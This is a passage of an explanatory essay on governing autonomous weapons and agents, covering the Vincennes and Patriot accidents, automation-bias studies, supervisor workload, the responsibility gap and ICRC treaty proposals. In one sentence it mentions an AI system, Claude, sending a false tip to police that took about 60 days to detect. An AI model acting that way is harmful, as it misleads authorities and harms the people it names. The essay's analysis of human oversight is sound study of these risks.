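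The design of the system may have contributed in another way. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, explains that the captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474. By then the network had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that really was descending, far away over the Gulf of Oman. The answer the captain got was therefore correct for the jet but not for the airliner. The 1988 reviewers could not explain the false altitude reports, but their findings record that another ship gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft over 100 miles away. This makes Cox's explanation plausible, though it may not account for all the petty officer's reports.

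The crew misread accurate measurements from Aegis. According to the official report, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. Some later writers contradict the report by describing the crew as overruling a computer that was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

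The nearby frigate USS Sides had a less advanced radar than the Vincennes, but its captain correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing and showed no sign of a fighter's radar. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information than he did.

### Two aircraft lost to Patriot

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both times the system reported a missile that did not exist.

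The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not indicate. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and launched in what they believed was self-defence.

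The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the crew had followed their rules. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery was also working largely alone. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

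Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. Its missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

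The officer had a working way to prevent the launch but removed it without realizing, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later examined the losses for the Army, thought the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

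Hawley traces the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything that appeared would be hostile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an attack under way.

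The Defense Science Board (2005) reached similar conclusions about Patriot. It described the operating procedure as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and judged this a poor match for a war in which Patriot faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The two losses amount to about one for every 20,500 flights, but they account for two of the 11 times that American Patriot units fired, or 18%. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system that rarely misidentifies an aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its attacks.

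The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own inquiry was blunter about training, calling the system too lethal for crews prepared to such a limited standard. The inquiry also criticised "rote drills" that taught routines instead of judgment. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training had not covered this.

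### Opposite mistakes

Telling operators to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew, whose instruments were right, but hurt the Patriot crews, whose instruments were wrong. Telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. The crews needed a quick way to check a particular claim, such as a second source for the altitude or a view of friendly flights in the area.

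Adding people does not necessarily provide an independent check. Three others on the Vincennes supported the mistaken report that the airliner was descending, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached this view on their own. If they were only repeating the first report, their agreement added no evidence that it was correct.

The accidents also differ in what a supervisor could have fixed at the time. The Vincennes's screens showed the correct altitude, so a calmer crew could have found it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no transponder reply and a poor link to headquarters. They could have waited, but watching their screen more closely would not have shown them that the aircraft was British.

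### What happens when people only watch

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the Patriot losses, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments suggest that long periods of boredom make the panic worse.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the software fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide once they had to work alone, and how much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. They most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working through the problem to passively receiving the answer.

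This matters for any weapon that allows only a short time for a veto, because a supervisor who needs several seconds to work out what is happening may be too late to stop it. However, the task was not military, and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about artificial laboratory tasks apply here too. Hawley reached much the same conclusion from 35 years of work with air defences. He considers it unreasonable to expect sustained, reliable monitoring from people.

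Other experiments test whether people accept bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

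People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take the higher rate in the middle group as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

However, the main measure was how often people switched, and switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are mostly guessing have good reason to take advice from a source described as well tested.

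The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues looks more directly at errors, and at people who may one day do this work. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the results were:

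| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, share of all AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI, even after the researchers allowed for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging, but the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes. The public had taken the survey three years earlier, and many of them were not American. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but the kind of person who goes to West Point may also explain it.

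They interpret the last row as people rejecting good advice, which is probably a misreading. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer did not reject any advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. Such trust might be well judged in real life, but the description in the experiment had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite,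 found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more reliable system may therefore leave its supervisor less prepared for its failures.

Participants in both aircraft experiments had to give an answer in every round, so the experiments tested a human in the loop. A human on the loop has to notice a problem and interrupt without being asked. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure failures to act, which may be the more dangerous kind of error with a supervised weapon.

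### How many drones can one person supervise?

Even an alert and well-trained supervisor can run out of time. Suppose one person supervises *n* drones, each drone sends *r* alerts per second, and each alert takes *t* seconds to review. Reviewing every alert requires a fraction *n* × *r* × *t* of the supervisor's time.

If 20 drones each send an alert every 300 seconds and each review takes 20 seconds, the load is 20 × 1/300 × 20, or 1.33. Four alerts arrive every minute, but the supervisor can review only three. After half an hour, 30 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes. With ten drones, the load is 0.67, so the supervisor is busy for 40 seconds of each minute and can keep up on average.

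Alerts can still wait when the load is below 1, because they do not arrive at even intervals. If the ten drones took turns and sent one alert exactly every 30 seconds, none would wait. If the alerts come at random at the same average rate, there is a 49% chance that another will arrive during the 20 seconds after any given alert. The supervisor may also have quiet periods, but cannot use them to review alerts that have not arrived yet.

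For random alerts and a fixed review time, queueing theory gives the average wait as load × *t* ÷ (2 × (1 − load)):

| Drones | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 0.67 | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 0.80 | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 0.93 | 140 seconds |
| 15 or more | 1 or more | Keeps growing |

Increasing the number of drones from 12 to 14 more than triples the wait. A commander who added drones gradually might see few problems until just before the supervisor became overwhelmed.

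The effect of a delay depends on what the drones do by default. If they need approval, they circle while they wait and may lose their targets. If they attack unless someone vetoes within ten seconds, many attacks will go ahead before the supervisor has looked at them, because ten drones would keep the supervisor busy two-thirds of the time. Even a supervisor who was free could not finish a 20-second review within the ten seconds.

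Real alerts are also likely to come in clusters. If all ten drones report a convoy at once, the supervisor takes three minutes to reach the last alert. The formula also leaves out rest, radio calls and a soldier's other duties, so it overstates how much a supervisor can handle.

A force can manage the load in three ways, each with a drawback. Software could send fewer alerts, but it would then make more decisions by itself. The force could add supervisors, but that would use up the labour it hoped to save. Or supervisors could work faster, but to keep up with 20 drones they would have to spend less than 15 seconds on each alert, which is less than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers alleged was spent on each name on Lavender's list.

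Extra safeguards increase the load. A hypothetical scenario in The Cove gives an Australian commander 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an AI, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser. The proposed checks include reading out the AI's confidence and the source of its data, and getting a second officer's approval for riskier strikes. These are sensible, and some might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. But if they added ten seconds to each review, the load from ten drones would rise from 0.67 to 1, and the queue would keep growing.

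### Control before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept all of this and still argue, as Horowitz does, that people exercise their judgment before launch. Commanders can set limits on area, time and type of target hours ahead, using maps, intelligence and a lawyer's advice, instead of deciding in the last ten seconds. Boredom and panic can affect a supervisor but not limits that are already set, and setting them for 20 drones need not take much longer than for one.

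In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. This test sets no standard for the quality of human involvement, and it draws attention away from what people did earlier. The answer also depends on what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only on it if it covers just the car's speed. DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control, which people could establish at several stages of developing and using a system.

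The case is stronger still because people with full control can also make fatal mistakes. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data and full authority over the decision, and they killed 290 civilians. Patriot's automation had faults, but it also protected people. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks highly automatic operation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, when a supervisor who insisted on checking everything could let missiles through.

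A commander can greatly reduce the risk to civilians by limiting the area and time a weapon searches. Suppose the software would mistake some civilian vehicles for tanks, and on average one of these vehicles enters each 100 square kilometres every hour. A weapon that searches 4 square kilometres for ten minutes would encounter about 0.007 such vehicles, or one in every 150 missions. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours would encounter two per mission. The second mission exposes 300 times as many civilian vehicles to the software's mistakes, even though the software is equally good in both cases.

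However, this kind of control works only if the limits suit the place where the weapon is used. The Tornado accident was partly a failure of control before activation. People had programmed Patriot's criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the threat from Iraq. Planners had also set the aircraft's route home without allowing for the location and range of the Patriot batteries. Both decisions contributed to the deaths, though neither was made under the pressure of a one-minute deadline.

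The commander's information also has to stay accurate until the attack. A road that is empty at launch may be full of refugees an hour later, so the less a commander can learn after launch, the less time the weapon should be allowed to operate. Someone must be able to recall the weapon if conditions change, or it must stop by itself when its time runs out or when it can no longer determine whether it is within its limits.

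Those who set the limits need to understand the software at least as well as a live supervisor would. An instruction to "attack only tanks" limits a weapon only as far as its software can recognise tanks. A commander needs error rates from realistic tests with plenty of civilian and friendly vehicles, because a test range full of targets would not reveal the problem that Patriot had over Iraq. Hawley reported in 2017 that when tests of updated Patriot software departed from the script, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred.

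The argument from human error needs similar evidence. To show that a weapon is safer than a person, its owner would have to compare the two on the same task, with the same information and mix of targets. The Vincennes and Patriot accidents don't allow that comparison because they involved different systems, threats and amounts of warning. Software also repeats its mistakes, so every Patriot battery with the same overly broad criteria could have misclassified the Tornado.

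A Phalanx gun on a warship in open water comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It can only hit targets near the ship, its crew can switch it off, and civilian aircraft rarely approach a warship at the speed of a missile. A loitering munition that searches a busy district for hours without a radio link meets almost none of them, even if its commander defined the search area carefully.

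## When does independent action become a practical governance problem?

A high level of autonomy doesn't by itself make a system a governance problem. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) counts a thermostat as fully autonomous while its owner is out, because the owner learns whether it worked only on coming home. Thermostats still don't need a governance policy, because the worst likely result of a failure is a cold house.

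Seven conditions say more. Independent action becomes harder to govern when:

- it takes effect before anyone can intervene;
- people give the system a class of cases to act on, and not a particular case;
- it covers an area or period wide enough for circumstances to change;
- nobody can undo the harm;
- people find the system's behaviour hard to predict;
- many copies act at once;
- nobody is answerable for the result.

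Most of these factors appear in both Scharre's paper and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The overlap is some reason to take the factors seriously, because Scharre wrote about safety, setting the law aside, and the ICRC wrote about the law.

### Too late to intervene

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before someone corrects it. Supervisors often can't prevent the first mistake, because they learn of the fault from it, but they can prevent the next one.

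Suppose a drone carries eight missiles, and a fault makes it mistake civilian radars for military ones. If a person approves each shot and sees the result of the first, the damage may stop at one radar. If nobody can intervene, the drone may fire all eight. This safeguard depends on the person getting useful information between shots, because someone who sees only the software's label would probably approve all eight.

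The time available to intervene also depends on the speed of the machine. Scharre compares a slow self-driving car, whose attentive passenger can use the brake, with one in dense motorway traffic whose passenger isn't watching. In the second car, he writes, the steering wheel gives only "the illusion of control". Experiments on supervision also show that people who have only been watching take longer to respond.

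### A class of cases

An owner who names a particular case, such as one lorry or one email to a customer, can check it before the system acts. If the owner names a class of cases instead, they can check only the definition beforehand, not whether it fits each case the system finds.

Autonomous weapons are safer to use against some classes of target than others. The law of war treats tanks, warships and military radars as military objectives by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, such as a hotel while troops are staying in it. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon that searches for such trucks could easily attack the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians.

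Better image recognition wouldn't solve this, because a correct label doesn't show who is inside. Advertising has a milder version of the problem. A system told to find people interested in losing weight may well find people with eating disorders, who fit the definition but especially shouldn't see the advert.

A weapon can fly itself a long way without raising this governance problem. The Singapore research school RSIS reports that the US used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that navigates to its target by itself, against Iran in February 2026. If staff chose each target beforehand, they gave the drone specific targets rather than a class of targets to choose from.

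### Time for things to change

A wider search exposes more civilian vehicles to the software's mistakes. A longer one also makes the commander's information older.

Suppose a commander knows that a road is clear of civilians, and that there is a 10% chance each hour that civilians will enter it. The chance that the road has stayed clear is 90% after one hour, 53% after six and 28% after twelve. These figures are illustrative. The hourly chance of civilians arriving would be far lower on the open ocean and far higher near a town under attack.

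The ICRC concludes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Nobody could do that for a weapon with thousands of possible targets, so the ICRC argues that lawful use already requires tight limits. It acknowledges that states disagree about when an "attack" begins, but holds that each attack begins at activation because that is the last point at which a person makes a judgment.

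### Harm that nobody can undo

When people can reverse a mistake, they can find it late and still fix it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or refund a customer, and use the mistake to improve the system. If a mistake would kill someone, checking for it only helps before it happens.

Many actions are only partly reversible. A publisher can withdraw a false accusation but can't make readers forget it. A user can change a leaked password but not a leaked medical history. An action can also become irreversible as time passes, so a short delay before an agent sends an email is more useful than letting its owner delete the email afterwards.

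### Not knowing where it fails

Complex systems mostly do what their makers expect, but Scharre worries that people can't establish where they will stop doing so. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave when the aircraft crossed it.

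Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, make the limits harder to find. In a 2015 study that Scharre describes, image classifiers identified pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with over 99.6% confidence. Such software is much better now, but an enemy has a strong reason to look for images that still fool it, and a high confidence score would not reveal the mistake.

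The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects nobody can understand or predict to "blind firing". It also says that machine-learning weapons that can change their behaviour after activation are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, as are complex swarms, which would make both illegal under existing law. This may go too far for swarms, because armies have always relied on probabilities. An artillery officer can predict how widely shells will spread, though not where a particular one will land, using data from many earlier shells fired in similar conditions. A swarm's owner would need comparable data, which becomes less useful when an opponent keeps changing tactics.

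### The same mistake many times

A flaw in one copy of a program is normally in all of them. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day, and their errors are unrelated. There will be about ten errors a day, and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 identical drones instead share a fault that appears on one day in a hundred, there will be no errors on 99 of those days and 1,000 on the other.

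The average is ten errors a day in both cases, but an army can absorb ten scattered errors a day, whereas 1,000 in an afternoon might start a war. Scharre warns in particular of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

### A rough estimate of harm

A simple formula brings most of these conditions together:

**expected harm before correction = actions per hour × chance of error × harm per error × hours until stopped**

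Errors are more likely when classes are broad, circumstances change or behaviour is unpredictable. Irreversibility raises the harm per error, and extra copies raise the number of actions. The last term in the formula depends on whether anyone can intervene. Answerability isn't one of the terms, but it affects whether anyone has a strong reason to reduce them.

The figures below are illustrative. The publishing agent posts articles over a long weekend with nobody checking. The armed drone carries several missiles and searches for vehicles.

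| Term | Publishing agent | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 200 posts | 2 attacks |
| Chance of error | 1% | 5% |
| Harm per error | $50 | 3 deaths |
| Hours until stopped | 72 | 1 |
| Expected harm | $7,200 | 0.3 deaths |

Doubling any term doubles the result, so a term can dominate only by being extreme or by varying much more than the others.

For the publishing agent, that term is the hours until someone stops it. If an editor stopped it within 15 minutes, the expected harm would be at most $25. If nobody noticed for 60 days, about as long as it took to detect and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, the expected harm would reach $144,000. The owner should therefore spend money on catching mistakes early, for example by having someone read a sample of posts every hour.

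The drone's risk comes mainly from the harm each error does. If a regulator valued a life at $10 million, one mistaken attack would cost as much as 600,000 bad posts, which the publishing agent would need 34 years to produce. Stopping the drone after half an hour would halve the expected deaths, but it could not undo any that had already happened. Operators have to take most of the useful precautions before launch, by choosing an emptier area, a smaller warhead or a more recognisable kind of target.

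A loitering munition destroys itself in its only attack, so reacting afterwards cannot prevent a second mistake by the same munition. With the same error rate, each attack causes 0.15 expected deaths however quickly anyone reacts. Reaction time does matter across a whole fleet. A force that launches 100 a day and takes five days to discover that they are hitting the wrong vehicles should expect 75 deaths. Checking the results of strikes shortens that delay, but armed forces tend to neglect it.

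The formula has some serious weaknesses. An average hides the difference between ten scattered errors and a thousand simultaneous ones. The terms also affect one another. If an update halves the error rate and supervisors relax so much that they take twice as long to notice a fault, the expected harm is unchanged. The formula also leaves out the harm of doing nothing, which could mean losing a ship that is under missile attack.

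### Five systems compared

| Condition | Drafting tool | Automated advertising system | Ship's point defence | Drone that searches for vehicles | Target-recommendation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect before anyone can intervene | No | Yes, unless someone checks each advert | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, if it has no radio link | No |
| Acts on a class | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: it searches by class, but people approve particular targets |
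| Wide area or long duration | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible harm | Not until the user sends the text | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a strike follows |
| Hard to predict | Yes | Yes | Less than the others | Yes | Yes |
| Many copies | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | Yes: one model scans many feeds |
| Nobody answerable | No: the user is | Partly: the advertiser may not have seen the advert | No: the captain is | Disputed | Partly: the commander relies on what the software shows |

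The conditions in this table aren't equally important, so counting the answers would be a poor way to use it. A system most needs careful governance when its mistakes take effect before anyone can stop them and nobody can undo them. The other conditions make mistakes more likely or more numerous.

Point defence, such as the Phalanx gun, has that dangerous combination, so it needs rules. Fairly simple rules can work because the gun has a short range, its criteria are known and the captain decides when to switch on automatic mode. The searching drone has the same combination but lacks these advantages.

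Target-recommendation software is assistive, so it ranks below the gun on most scales of autonomy, but it could do more harm. If officers spend 20 seconds on each name, their approval provides little protection, and a single flaw in the software can put thousands of people on a list. The advertising system acts more independently than the targeting software, but most of its mistakes cost money, and ordinary consumer law can deal with many of them.

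### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his example, nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

His argument begins with a condition for fighting justly, that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths a war causes. To kill people without anyone taking responsibility is, he argues, to treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then considers three candidates:

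- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control its later choices, much as parents can't control children who have left home.
- **The commander.** The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine into battle. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame someone who did not control that choice.
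- **The machine.** Responsibility implies that punishment makes sense, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way people would take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because no one can properly be held responsible for what they do. He compares them with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear the responsibility themselves.

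Sparrow's argument is narrower than people often suppose, because the responsibility gap he describes arises only with machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A munition that compares images with a picture of a tank has no beliefs or values about, for example, the burden of guarding prisoners. Today's AI agents, which plan over many steps, are closer to what he had in mind, but philosophers disagree about whether such planning makes a choice the machine's own.

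One part of his argument does apply to current systems. He imagines a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that an AI has labelled friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the label is wrong, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves. Officers who approve targets that software proposes are in much the same position.

Sparrow allows that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, so his objection depends on how often this happens. If investigators of real accidents could usually identify someone who knew of the danger, or should have known, the responsibility gap would be small in practice. The inquiries into the Patriot losses traced them to particular decisions about criteria, routes and training. This is evidence against such a gap for weapons of that kind, although no single person made enough of those decisions to bear most of the blame.

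### The reply from command responsibility

Militaries usually hold the commander responsible for choosing to use a weapon. An officer who fires artillery knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and answers for the decision to fire. The US takes this view of autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates argue that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems.

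Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery. He found it odd to treat a smart weapon's choices as mere scatter, because armies buy such weapons on the understanding that they will choose targets better than a shell does. This is a fair point about how sellers describe the weapons, but it doesn't really defeat the comparison, because a commander can answer for the risk they imposed without having controlled each result. Similarly, a zoo director who lets a tiger roam the car park is to blame if it attacks someone, even though the director didn't choose the victim.

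The reply works less well for careful commanders. If a commander relied on proper tests and set sensible limits, but the weapon still killed a family, a criminal court would probably find no crime, because serious charges usually require intent or knowledge. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the person would have volunteered. It might also make that person cautious about approving the weapon. But the arrangement would work only if it carried real penalties.

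### Tracking and tracing

Both sides of this argument assume that responsibility depends on control, but neither defines control exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. In the adapted version, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions.

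The first is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if those facts were different. An image classifier in one experiment seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Its answers were right, but a photograph of a husky in snow would have revealed that it was tracking the wrong thing. A weapon could likewise pass its tests by recognising the mud around tanks rather than the tanks themselves.

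The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody is in control, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The Patriot crews were in a similar position, because their training had left out misclassifications that testers already knew about.

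This definition doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The legal scholar Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come well before an attack, but doubt that following a procedure is enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that particular place, its resistance to hacking and the training of its operators, and an order to consider all this doesn't give the general the ability to do it.

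Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an illegal attack has meaningful control over it and is plainly guilty.

The account is weak where it relies on the word "relevant". Someone has to decide whose reasons the system should track and how reliably, and people who disagree about the ethics of an attack will disagree about that too. Tracing is easier to test, because researchers could show commanders a range of realistic scenes and ask them to predict what the weapon would do in each. Commanders who couldn't predict its mistakes would not understand it well enough to control it, regardless of their orders.

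### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. It would restrict all the others:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars.
- **Duration and area:** limits on how long the weapon operates and how far it ranges.
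- **Scale:** a limit on the number of strikes in one operation.
- **Situation:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person must be able to watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. A weapon that doesn't allow this must be able to destroy or disable itself.

These correspond closely to the first five conditions, and the limit on scale would also reduce the damage from a shared fault.

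The ban on targeting people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to fire. Wounded soldiers are also protected, and may lie still, wave or crawl towards the enemy. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using a weapon that relies on a general target profile would not risk breaking the law. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the broader claim that machines could never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. The ICRC's argument depends instead on what sensors and target profiles can detect.

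According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons apart from mines already operate within similar limits. They attack missiles, radars or warships, usually away from civilians, and a person nearly always supervises them. This suggests that the limits would do little to restrict armed forces today. They would be more restrictive in future, because loitering munitions that seek out vehicles are designed for much less orderly places.

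The limit on situations would have the largest effect, since much ground fighting takes place in and around towns. The limit would apply only to autonomous weapons. If the enemy parked its tanks in villages to protect them, a pilot could still select and attack them, provided the attack was otherwise lawful.

A bigger difficulty is that the ICRC gives no figures for hours, square kilometres or strikes. Weapons rules can include such figures. For example, to fall outside the ban on cluster munitions, a weapon must, among other things, have fewer than ten submunitions. Tests could help set limits for autonomous weapons. Engineers could run the same weapon for ten minutes, one hour and six hours in realistic surroundings and record how often it attacked something its commander hadn't intended. If errors rose steeply after an hour, that would support a limit of about an hour. If they barely rose,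 such a limit would make the weapon less useful militarily and add little protection.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The US government argued at UN talks in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm. Weapons could disable themselves if they missed, and software could help them hit their intended targets. A robot also has less need than a soldier to shoot first in self-defence, so it could wait until a threat was clear. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar case. Scharre accepts that people make fatal mistakes in war and sometimes commit atrocities, and machines don't act out of revenge as soldiers can.

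In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow took the case for autonomous targeting in some limited settings more seriously than he had before. It would be hard to defend a ban on a weapon that reliably killed fewer civilians than any alternative.

But much of this benefit doesn't require software to choose the target. A drone with terminal guidance hits more accurately after a pilot has selected a vehicle, and a remotely operated robot can also wait before firing, because its operator isn't in danger. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and the same weapon with a person approving each attack. The ICRC argues that if another feasible weapon would let someone intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it. The case for full autonomy is stronger where no such weapon would work, for example under heavy jamming, when the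 alternative might be an artillery barrage.

A larger number of attacks can also outweigh a lower error rate. If people choose the wrong target in 4% of 1,000 attacks, and software does so in 2% of 3,000, the mistakes rise from 40 to 60.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, recommends that governments consider how AI might improve the conduct of war and that people debating the subject demand evidence. A good trial would compare trained crews with autonomous software in the same realistic scenarios, while an opposing team tried new tricks. It would count missed targets as well as wrongful attacks, because counting only wrongful attacks would favour a weapon that never fired. Researchers would still need data from actual wars on both the total number of civilians killed and the number per attack, because a trial can't show how many more attacks an army would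 make with the weapon.

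## What do laws and treaty talks require of autonomous systems?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict governs every attack, including one in which software chose the target. Governments disagree mainly about whether that law is enough.

### The law that already applies

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a commander needs good reason to believe that a weapon can tell such targets from civilians where it will search. Proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the rest of the battle and may be gone an hour after launch. The rule on precautions requires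 attack planners to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call off the attack if they learn it would be unlawful. Nobody can call off a loitering munition that has no radio link, so its user has to take all the precautions before launch.

These duties fall on people. They do not require anyone to approve each attack separately, and they set no minimum time for checking a target, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew with 40 seconds to stop a missile can check little. A headquarters that decides to attack 1,000 targets in a day has a weaker excuse for limited checks, because it has arguably created its own shortage of time.

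Article 36 of the protocol also requires a government that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law. A lawyer can review a rifle largely from its design, but needs realistic test results to judge a weapon that picks its own targets. Each government reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results.

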